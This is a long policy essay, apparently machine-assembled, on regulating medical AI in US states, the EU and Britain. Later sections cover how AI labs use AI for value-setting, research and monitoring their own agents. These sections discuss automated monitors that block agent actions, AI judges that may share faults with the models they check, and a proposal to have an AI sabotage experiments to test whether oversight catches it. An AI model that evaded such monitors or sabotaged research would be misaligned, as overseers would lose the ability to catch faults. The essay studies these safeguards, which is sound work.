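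In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American doctors, announced a policy that AI may not be licensed as a physician. The AMA's position is narrower than a ban on autonomous treatment, because a governance framework it published in October accepts that AI may take on clinical functions if evidence justifies giving it that authority. According to Bihorac, a footnote defines "licensure" in the framework as permission to operate in a defined capacity, not a licence to practise medicine.

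Cicero's critics can use this distinction and still accept that software could be good at some tasks. A state might authorise an AI to renew blood-pressure drugs and withdraw permission if errors rise, while a physician's licence would still bind a person whom a board can question and discipline. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania doubts that the label makes much difference. He told the Associated Press that Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He does not oppose AI prescribing, but thinks it should meet standards comparable to the testing and training of doctors.

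The AMA's liability brief, also from October, bases each party's responsibility on its authority, information and ability to prevent harm. These criteria resemble the conditions for moral responsibility that Sterz and colleagues proposed, and they do not fit well with Utah's practice of putting a physician's name on prescriptions she has not seen. Under the AMA's principle, the physician should be responsible for the protocol she approved, and the company for much of what happens under it.

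### Illinois and the chatbots outside its law

Illinois barred AI from providing therapy in August 2025 through HB 1806, which the American Medical Association (2025) lists among that year's state measures. The law lets only licensed professionals provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations or make treatment decisions on its own. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. California's legislature passed a bill with similar aims in 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

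Such a law protects the relationship between therapist and patient as well as the clinical decision, and the argument from empathy is strongest in therapy. It also prevents an insurer from sending a depressed patient to a chatbot and claiming to have provided therapy. Without it, a shortage of therapists could become an excuse never to hire more.

But the law covers services offered as therapy, and exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Suppose a woman in Illinois has to wait four months for a therapist. Her clinic is not allowed to offer her an AI program that conducts therapy between appointments, even if a therapist reads the transcripts every evening. She can still discuss the same things with a general-purpose chatbot, and no clinician will read that conversation unless she shows it to one.

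Unsupervised chatbots may already have contributed to serious harm. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) reports that in January 2026 companies settled five lawsuits by families who alleged that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and severe mental health crises. The families alleged that the systems had no reliable age checks and no procedure for getting clinical help. The settlements do not establish that the allegations were true. Nor can the cases show that Illinois's ban made anything worse, because they came from Florida, New York, Colorado and Texas. People used general chatbots for comfort before the ban, and they do so in states without one.

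Nobody seems to have measured how many people switch to a general chatbot because a supervised service is unavailable. Researchers could compare the use of general chatbots for mental health in Illinois and neighbouring states before and after the ban in August 2025. The ban keeps clinics from replacing therapists, and it does little harm if few people switch. If many do, it has moved Illinois residents from the most supervised kind of AI service to the least supervised.

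States have other options. Nevada bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care, which at least makes it harder to sell a chatbot as a therapist. Utah's 2025 law lets companies offer mental health chatbots but requires the chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what they may do with personal information. Existing licensing law may also apply to some chatbots. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint that the law firm Holland & Knight describes as the first action of its kind by a state medical board.

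### Are states in a race?

The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* openly appeals to competition. It presents the bill as an "Anti-California" strategy that would attract capital and jobs, and calls the 90-day limit a "shot clock". Doctronic says it chose Utah partly because the state's programme for testing AI was the most mature, and it has talked to regulators in Arizona. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies.

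Medical licensing gives a state with strict rules some protection from competition with looser states. A company that treats patients by video or chatbot generally has to follow the law of the state where the patient is. If an AI company moved from Chicago to Salt Lake City, Illinois would lose the jobs but still decide whether the company could treat people in Illinois. So a state that requires a clinician doesn't lose its patients to Utah's rules the way a hospital can lose an insurer to a cheaper neighbour.

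Utah's approach doesn't fit race dynamics very well either, because its officials don't seem to be giving up a precaution they would rather keep. They appear to think that doctors may not need to approve every routine renewal, and they would presumably test this even if no other state were interested. If they are right, other states would be copying a good idea. But those states might copy it before Utah has results, because the acne app is cheap and its savings are visible immediately, while a rare harm may take years to appear.

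So far the stricter states have not relaxed their rules. Illinois still has its ban, and California has passed AB 1979. Even Utah tightened the Doctronic agreement after its launch. But this record covers less than two years, and the companies have barely begun to show other states what they could save.

China provides partial evidence against the broader claim that countries competing in AI cannot keep such limits. Its National Health Commission issued trial rules in 2022 that require the treating doctor to write an online prescription personally and prohibit the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Unless the commission has since relaxed them, China has stricter rules on prescribing than Utah, despite its great ambitions in AI. The ban's existence doesn't show how well online clinics obey it. The ban also does little to hold China back in its rivalry with the United States,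 because a developer can improve a model without letting it prescribe. The example therefore gives no reason to expect restraint in developing models, but it weakens the argument of an American company that cites China as a reason to remove doctors from prescribing.

### Federal pressure on state law

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states with laws the administration considers onerous could also lose some broadband funding. The administration still needs a court to strike down a state law or Congress to override it, because an executive order cannot repeal one.

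Congress has considered overriding state laws that affect AI, but the proposal that has attracted the most notice in health care would leave most medical licensing alone. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) describes the proposal, a draft bill released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state laws on the development of AI models. A rule about who may prescribe a drug concerns how a model is used, so the draft would probably not override it, though a broader bill could.

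A state's ordinary medical practice act is probably safer from federal challenge than a law aimed at AI. Such acts have long required a licence to diagnose or treat, without mentioning software, and states have traditionally regulated the medical profession. Illinois's therapy law is easier to challenge because it names AI, though it too regulates professional practice. A state concerned about this could tie its restrictions to existing licensing law, as AB 1979 does.

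Strong federal control might not help AI companies, because Utah's pilots also depend on state power. Utah can waive its own rules, but not federal law on prescriptions or the Food and Drug Administration's authority over medical devices. Some experts think Doctronic's chatbot falls under that authority, and the company's executives would not say whether they had sought the agency's permission. The agency has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). If it decided to intervene, it might stop the pilot whatever Utah thought of the results.

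Federal payments may affect the human role sooner than pre-emption does. In July 2026 Medicare's administrators proposed a separate payment category for clinical software, beginning with 21 billing codes for services such as interpreting electrocardiograms. Holland & Knight point out that each additional use of such software costs little, so paying a fee each time could increase use without improving patients' health. A clinic that earns the fee whether or not a doctor studies the result would also have less reason to pay for the doctor's time, even in a state that had not changed its licensing law.

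## Europe's legal duty of human oversight and its postponement

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies in all 27 member countries, so an American company has less choice of rules there than at home, where it can start in another state if it dislikes one state's rules on medical AI. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include most software that helps diagnose patients. Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet, and in July 2026 the EU gave makers of medical devices an extra year, until August 2028.

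### What Article 14 requires

Most of Article 14 concerns the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. Providers can build safeguards into the software, specify measures for the deployer (the hospital or other organisation that uses the system), or do both. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

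The provider must also enable the overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
2. stay aware of automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

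The list covers two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Overriding and stopping a system require causal power, while understanding and interpreting it require epistemic access. If the software left a patient's swollen calf out of its summary for a doctor, the provider would have trouble showing that she could interpret the output correctly. But the list would not stop a hospital from paying her a bonus for clearing proposals quickly.

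Laws rarely name a psychological tendency, but the AI Act names automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Providers must make overseers aware of it, but much of its cause lies in the workplace, which providers don't control. Awareness may not help much. A provider could arguably comply by putting a warning in the training material, but experienced radiologists, who have presumably heard such warnings, still followed many of the wrong suggestions in the mammography experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to draw on research into the bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable.

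Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each output. An automated insulin pump could comply if the patient or a clinician can follow what it does and stop it. The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. The deployer of such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although governments can waive this for police and border work. A diagnosis needs no such confirmation under Article 14. A system like the one in Utah's final phase, where physicians would check only a sample of prescription renewals, might therefore satisfy Article 14, though each country's law on prescribing would still apply.

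### What the hospital must do

Article 26 sets out the main duty of deployers, such as hospitals. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises it as a duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Hospitals must also give these people the support they need. A hospital would break this rule if it put a receptionist in charge of checking brain scans, or if it used a radiologist but did not let her overrule the software.

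It is less clear whether a hospital may give that radiologist 30 seconds for each scan. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time. A regulator could argue that a radiologist this rushed lacks the "necessary support", or that oversight at that speed isn't effective. Californian regulators will face a similar problem with AB 1979, since it requires only that clinicians retain the ability to exercise judgement. The European wording is somewhat stronger because it puts a staffing duty directly on the hospital.

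### How a diagnostic device comes to count as high-risk

Article 6 of the EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex I includes the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, so a medical device that uses AI in either of these ways is high-risk if the regulation requires an outside assessment.

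For software, the second test depends mainly on Rule 11 of the device regulation. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa at least, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess devices in class IIa or above. A program that marks bleeds on brain scans therefore counts as high-risk. A scribe that only transcribes a consultation usually isn't a medical device, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it.

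Some health software can also count as high-risk because it serves one of the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triaging emergency patients or deciding who is eligible for public health care. The two routes to high-risk status now have different deadlines.

### The argument from competitiveness

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known argument for loosening the EU's technology rules. In *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission, he argued that Europe was falling behind the United States largely because it had missed out on digital technology, and that heavy and inconsistent regulation was holding back its young companies. A year later he called for a pause in the high-risk stage of the AI Act, in areas including health, until the EU better understood its drawbacks.

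Companies had requested much the same. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. MedTech Europe, which represents device makers, wanted medical devices removed from the Act's main list of products, so that manufacturers would be regulated mainly under device law.

The competitive argument for delay is weaker for medical devices than for AI in general. Article 14 applies to anyone who sells in the EU, so a European company doesn't lose sales there to an American rival that skipped the oversight features. It can still suffer if it is small and can't afford the lawyers, or if investors prefer companies that launch first in America. Those are reasons to make compliance cheaper, but a delay does that only if someone uses the time to simplify the rules.

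### The new dates

The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament and the member states' ministers adopted it in June 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for systems in Annex III would have begun.

| Route to high-risk status | Old date | New date |
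|---|---|---|
| Annex III purposes, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the delay as 16 months for the first group and 12 months for the second. Most diagnostic software is in the second group.

### The case for waiting

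According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards, the arrangements for assessing products and the Commission's guidelines weren't ready. A manufacturer that follows an officially recognised standard can presume it has complied with the law. Without one, it has to persuade a notified body that a radiologist can "effectively" oversee its software, and neither side knows what evidence would be enough. Gaube and colleagues found it hard to turn duties of oversight into testable criteria, which makes the standards more important.

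Manufacturers also complain of double regulation. Device law already requires a diagnostic program to have clinical evidence and a notified body's approval, and it requires the maker to reduce errors in use and monitor the product after sale. The AI Act lets companies combine the paperwork for the two laws, but they still have to meet both. Every month this adds keeps a useful tool from patients. If a program worked as well as the one in the Swedish screening trial, a year's delay would mean many more hours of work for radiologists at a short-staffed clinic.

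These are good reasons to delay the duties that depend on technical standards, but they are less persuasive for the hospital's duties, which the Omnibus also postponed. A hospital doesn't need an engineering standard to choose a trained radiologist and give her authority to reject the software's output. The EU could have kept the original date for the hospital's duties.

### Devices sold before the deadline

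The main objection to the delay is that hospitals will keep buying diagnostic AI in the meantime, and much of it may never have to meet Article 14. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the deadline unless their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Omnibus clarified this exemption. Apparently, if one unit was on the market before the deadline, later units of the same model are also exempt.

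Suppose a company sells a scan reader to one hospital in July 2028 and to 200 more over the next five years. If the design stays essentially unchanged, the product does not have to meet Article 14, and none of the 201 hospitals has to assign competent overseers under Article 26. A later cut-off date for systems that public authorities use may bring some public hospitals under these rules. For the remaining hospitals, a one-year delay could exempt the product for as long as it is in use.

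The exemption also gives the company a reason not to improve its software, because a major redesign that made the program easier to question would bring it under the Act. Patients still have some protection, since device law applies throughout.

### Postponement and repeal

The Omnibus left the wording of the duty unchanged. In its current text of the Act, the European Commission marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and Article 14 has no such marks. Unless the EU changes the law again, the duty will begin to apply to new devices on 2 August 2028. If the EU had repealed the duty instead of postponing it, supporters of oversight would have had to win a majority for a new law.

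Postponing the duty can still lead to its repeal in practice. The EU moved one deadline six days before it was due, so a manufacturer may reasonably doubt the next one and put off its preparations. If enough companies do this, they will be able to say in 2028 that the industry isn't ready.

A separate revision of device law, which the European Commission proposed in December 2025, could change more than the Omnibus did. It would move medical devices to a second list in the AI Act, for products that the EU regulates mainly through their own safety laws. Article 14 would no longer apply directly to those devices. For products already on that list, such as cars and aircraft, the Commission must take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the other law. It could do the same for devices, which would restore Article 14's requirements in another form. Until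 then, device makers would have no equivalent duty, because existing device law has no general rule on human oversight.

The hospital's duty to assign a competent person to oversee the system would be harder to replace. That duty comes from Article 26, which is not one of the design requirements the Commission must carry over, and device law deals mostly with manufacturers. The revision might therefore keep the requirement for a stop button but drop the hospital's duty.

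The Omnibus negotiators did not go that far. They treated medical devices differently from machinery, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* called a "partial compromise", and devices remained among the products with an August 2028 deadline. That leaves the larger question to the revision of device law.

### Britain's National Commission

Britain, which is outside the EU, has no equivalent of Article 14. Its government asked the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) to advise on a new framework. The commission's mission included protecting patients, attracting investment and helping to make the National Health Service the most AI-enabled health system in the world. It published 44 recommendations on 10 September.

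The commission had asked the public for evidence, and 761 people and organisations responded. According to *AI In Healthcare: What The National Commission Has Found*, they wanted human oversight to remain and AI to support clinical decisions without replacing the clinician. In every group, between 77% and 88% of respondents thought the law on liability was insufficient or had significant gaps. *Safe, Fast and Trusted*, by the trade association techUK, reports that two-thirds of industry respondents said the existing framework restricted innovation. techUK had asked for a fast track for low-risk tools and clearer rules on who is liable.

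Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* reports that Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, warned that clinicians could become a "liability sink", blamed for errors that a manufacturer or hospital was better placed to prevent. Henrietta Hughes, the commission's deputy chair, said patients wanted to know when clinicians were using AI and who was accountable if it went wrong.

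The commission proposes sharing responsibility among manufacturers, health care providers, professionals and regulators. It recommends that a manufacturer's contract with a hospital state which of them is responsible for each safeguard. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes the commission's hope that frontline staff will not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities". Such a contract could oblige the manufacturer to watch for falling accuracy and the hospital to give radiologists time for review. Article 14 also lets an AI provider specify measures for the hospital, but a contract gives each side a legal claim against the other. However, neither the radiologist nor her patient is a party to the contract, and the manufacturer and the hospital might both save money by leaving out the time for review.

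For newer systems, the commission recommends staged authorisation. Hospitals that could show they were ready would use a promising product first, with additional safeguards, while they gathered the evidence for full approval. This resembles Utah's phases, but a stage can limit where software is used without specifying how many of its decisions a doctor must see.

That choice matters most for autonomous systems. HSJ's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports that a government commission, presumably this one, has proposed that oversight of AI capable of autonomous decisions should "mirror" the assessment of health professionals. A junior doctor works under close supervision and earns more independence by passing exams and treating patients well. Software could earn independence in the same way, so no decision would be permanently reserved for a human. The comparison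 is also imperfect, because an update can change how a program behaves in every hospital overnight, which doesn't happen with doctors.

### What the British government has promised

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare: What The UK's New Regulatory Direction Means For Business* (2026). It committed to reforming the law on medical software, with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) leading the work, but no law changed that day.

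Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) reports that the MHRA intends to publish draft guidance by December 2026 on plans in which a manufacturer states in advance how it may alter its software after approval. By spring 2027, the MHRA will consult on how to classify medical AI and publish a detailed plan for the other reforms. A working group that includes the professional regulators and NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, will try to clarify each party's responsibilities.

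The consultation on classification could have the largest effect on oversight. HTN reports the commission's finding that many manufacturers of medical AI place their own products in Class I, the lowest risk class, so regulators know little about their risks and benefits. Under the EU's Rule 11, much of that software would need outside assessment. If Britain moves such products into a higher class, an independent assessor will examine how a clinician is supposed to check them. The MHRA is also considering exemptions for some software, as the industry wanted, and a tool that stops counting as a medical device would not get that examination.

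## People and AI in setting values and doing research at AI laboratories

The medical rules in Utah, California and Europe mostly concern the people who use or check a finished product. By then its developer has made choices that a clinician can't easily undo, such as how a chatbot should answer when a distressed user asks what dose of a painkiller is lethal. It could refuse, give the figure, or ask whether the user is safe. A nurse might need the figure, but a suicidal teenager might use it, so any policy helps some users and disadvantages others. AI companies used to teach their systems such policies by having people choose the better of two answers. AI systems now do much of that judging, along with a growing share of the research behind new models.

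### Why people should choose an AI's values

A popular chatbot affects many people who had no say in how it behaves, including some who never use it. It seems reasonable that the people it affects should authorise its values, much as voters authorise laws through their representatives. An AI system can't give that authorisation for them, however well it predicts their views, just as an accurate opinion poll can't pass a law.

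This argument supports choice by the public, but at present the people choosing are mostly company employees. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whom Belshaw quotes, thinks the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models lack "a traditional source of legitimacy". OpenAI has run pilot studies with about 1,000 people as a step towards wider public input, but a company can ignore such consultation, so it falls well short of authorisation.

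Someone must also be accountable for the values a laboratory gives its AI. If a chatbot tells a teenager the lethal dose of a drug, his parents can demand an explanation from the company. An employee who wrote the policy can explain what she was trying to achieve, and can change it. Nobody can do that if the policy emerged from a million comparisons that a model made and no person read. The company could still accept liability, as a hospital can for its automated messages, but compensation wouldn't explain why the chatbot answered as it did.

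Finally, an AI judge may share the faults it is supposed to find. Suppose a chatbot tends to flatter users, and two judges each miss 10% of its flattering answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 1% of those answers get past both, but if the second judge is a copy of the first, 10% still do.

Defenders of AI judges can reply that people are slow and inconsistent, and that they often like flattery too. If a person needs a minute to compare two answers, 100,000 comparisons take her nearly 1,700 hours, or most of a working year. Experts also disagree with each other. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

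AI reviewers sometimes catch what experts miss. Anthropic estimates that an automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers and caused incidents on its Claude website. By the same estimate, the AI would have missed the other two-thirds, so this is better evidence for adding an AI reviewer than for removing the human one.

This reply counters only the worry about shared faults, which testing could confirm or dispel. The arguments from authorisation and answerability would hold even if the AI judge were better than any person, but they don't require a person to make every comparison. It may be enough for people to choose the principles, understand roughly how a system applies them, and be able to change them.

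### How AI took over the comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that made chatbots widely useful, works in three steps.

1. The system writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. People repeat this many thousands of times.
2. Developers train a second system, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score.
3. Developers adjust the original system so that it produces answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

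In the usual version of the second step, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training sets the scores so that these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Human judgement is already indirect here, because people judge only a sample of answers and the reward model applies their preferences to many more that nobody reads. If those people tended to favour confident answers, the reward model learns to favour them too, and the chatbot learns to sound confident.

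Anthropic went further in 2022 with a method it called Constitutional AI. A model criticised its own answers against written principles and rewrote them, and developers trained it on the rewritten answers. A model then chose which of two answers better fitted a principle, and developers trained a reward model on those choices. In the original version, people still compared answers for helpfulness, and the AI compared them for harm. Fortune (2026) describes the later method similarly, saying that the AI critiques and revises its own responses and that developers no longer rely solely on human feedback.

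People still write the principles, choose the tests and decide whether to release the model, and each of these decisions now matters more. In the older method, a person who misjudged an answer about painkillers affected one comparison among perhaps 100,000, but if someone writes a bad principle about dangerous information, the model may apply it to every relevant comparison.

### Constitutions and model specifications

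*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the January 2026 version of Anthropic's principles for its Claude models, lists "several Claude models" among its authors. The two lead authors are human, and outsiders can't tell from the author list how much the models contributed. A model could help by pointing out that two passages conflict. But Anthropic had trained earlier Claude models on earlier principles, so their suggestions may have carried old values into the new text, and the human authors could correct for this only where they noticed it.

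Claude also uses the constitution to produce training examples and to rank possible answers. AI therefore helps draft and apply the principles, although Anthropic's staff keep the authority to rewrite them.

Anthropic admits in the constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure. This admission is unusually frank, but it doesn't remove the pressure. OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), lists three goals for the company's models, the last of which includes a commercial interest: to empower developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. A refusal to state a lethal dose might serve both of the last two goals. When those goals conflict, the people choosing the chatbot's values have a financial interest in the result.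 A public body choosing values for the same chatbot would have no reason to include protecting the company's reputation among its goals.

The companies also differ in how much they leave to the model. In the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany describes the constitution as mostly broad standards, with few clear-cut rules. A rule such as "never state a lethal dose" settles the matter in advance, whereas a standard such as "respond as a caring and knowledgeable person would" leaves the model to decide whether it is talking to a nurse. Anthropic told Fortune that models need to understand the reasons for what it asks of them to show good judgement in new situations. Standards may well produce better answers than rules, but they transfer some of the choice from the constitution's writers to Claude.

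OpenAI prefers its models to follow a chain of command, made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal on their own. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. The chain of command keeps more of the choice with people, but OpenAI still made a moral decision when it settled whose instructions come first.

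Even when people decide what a document like OpenAI's Model Spec says, a model may not follow it. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. People can find the discrepancies only by testing, and if an AI judge grades those tests, it may miss faults it shares with the model.

### How much of the research AI does

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure covers lines that reach production and that the company can trace to Claude, while the 90% or more given by Anthropic's leaders includes scripts and experimental code. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

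Code is only part of research, so in September Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development AI does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which comes from the research group Epoch AI and runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where an AI finds a problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it without people. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

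In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It had set that goal the previous autumn, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, and is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

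OpenAI also reports that its research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents and doesn't show how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours that an agent spends on a dead end add as much to the figure as eight hours spent solving the problem. The figure also can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%, since a company could use many agents while people closely directed all of them.

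Anthropic and OpenAI are both assessing themselves. Anthropic based its index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and decide on releases is also the company's own account. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the evidence on research automation as almost entirely dependent on patchy information that companies disclose voluntarily.

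METR (2026), an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It also found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, because high automation figures advertise Claude but also strengthen the case for regulating the company.

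Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measuring both automation and whether oversight keeps up with it. They suggest, for example, having an AI try to sabotage an experiment to see whether the company's ordinary checks catch it. This resembles testing whether a radiologist notices planted errors, and it would be more informative than a statement that people remain in charge.

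### Whether review keeps pace

The most detailed evidence on what happens to human review comes from an ordinary software company. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

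The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

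Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of where human attention went:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Human approval without comment | 50 | about 146 |
| No human review | 11 | about 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People wrote a larger total number of substantive reviews than before, and the median reviewer wrote about as many per month, so reviewers don't seem to have become lazy. The volume of code grew faster than these reviews did, and silent approvals and automated reviews made up most of the difference. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so a manager watching it would have seen the success but not the change in how code was reviewed.

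The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than a new feature. But these signals can miss security flaws and code that is hard to maintain, and He and colleagues conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly. If quality did hold up, many of the earlier human reviews may have added little, and the company was right to save the time. The study can't settle that, and a company selling customer-support software has less to lose from a hidden flaw than a laboratory training a powerful model.

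Open-source projects give a similar impression. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests made by people working with AI received no explicit review before they were closed.

Anthropic reports that human code review has begun to slow its work too, and that an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more and that colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes him among other employees. These are individual impressions, but Selsam is describing his own work.

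Anthropic also uses AI to watch its agents. According to Mint, about 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person, which is few enough to read carefully. This review protects the company only if the AI ranks the transcripts well, so people would also need to read some that it rated harmless.

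### Where the AI's research fell short

Kirgis and colleagues tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tables of data have changed so much that a model's predictions may no longer hold. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results.

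They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including literature reviews, repairs to faulty computing environments and hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they lacked judgement about which results to believe and when to start again. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and chose a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests that couldn't have been conclusive, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

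The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, but they needed to rethink the research. Both agents also gave too much weight to one outside reviewing tool, which was more lenient than the others and recommended accepting early drafts. Even with good criticism available, someone still had to recognise which criticisms were fatal.

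Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approach. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all of the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Both companies have released stronger models since.

Anthropic's own results look much better, perhaps because its tasks had a clear score. In a project it published in April 2026, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. They were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring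 rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring judgement. Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A Claude judge that knew how each session ended preferred the suggestion of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best model at the time, to what the researcher did in 64% of cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The second result suggests that the judge wasn't simply favouring AI, and that these models were better at improving on a researcher's bad decisions than on good ones.

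How much this gap matters depends on what drives progress in AI. Anthropic argues that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research. If Anthropic is right, people could keep choosing research directions and still have little influence on the pace. And if models acquire better judgement than people, the argument that people should direct research because they are better at it will fail, just as the same argument would fail for a doctor whose software reads scans better than she does. People would then need to defend their role by arguing that they have a right to decide where the research leads.

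### Authority to decide and capacity to judge

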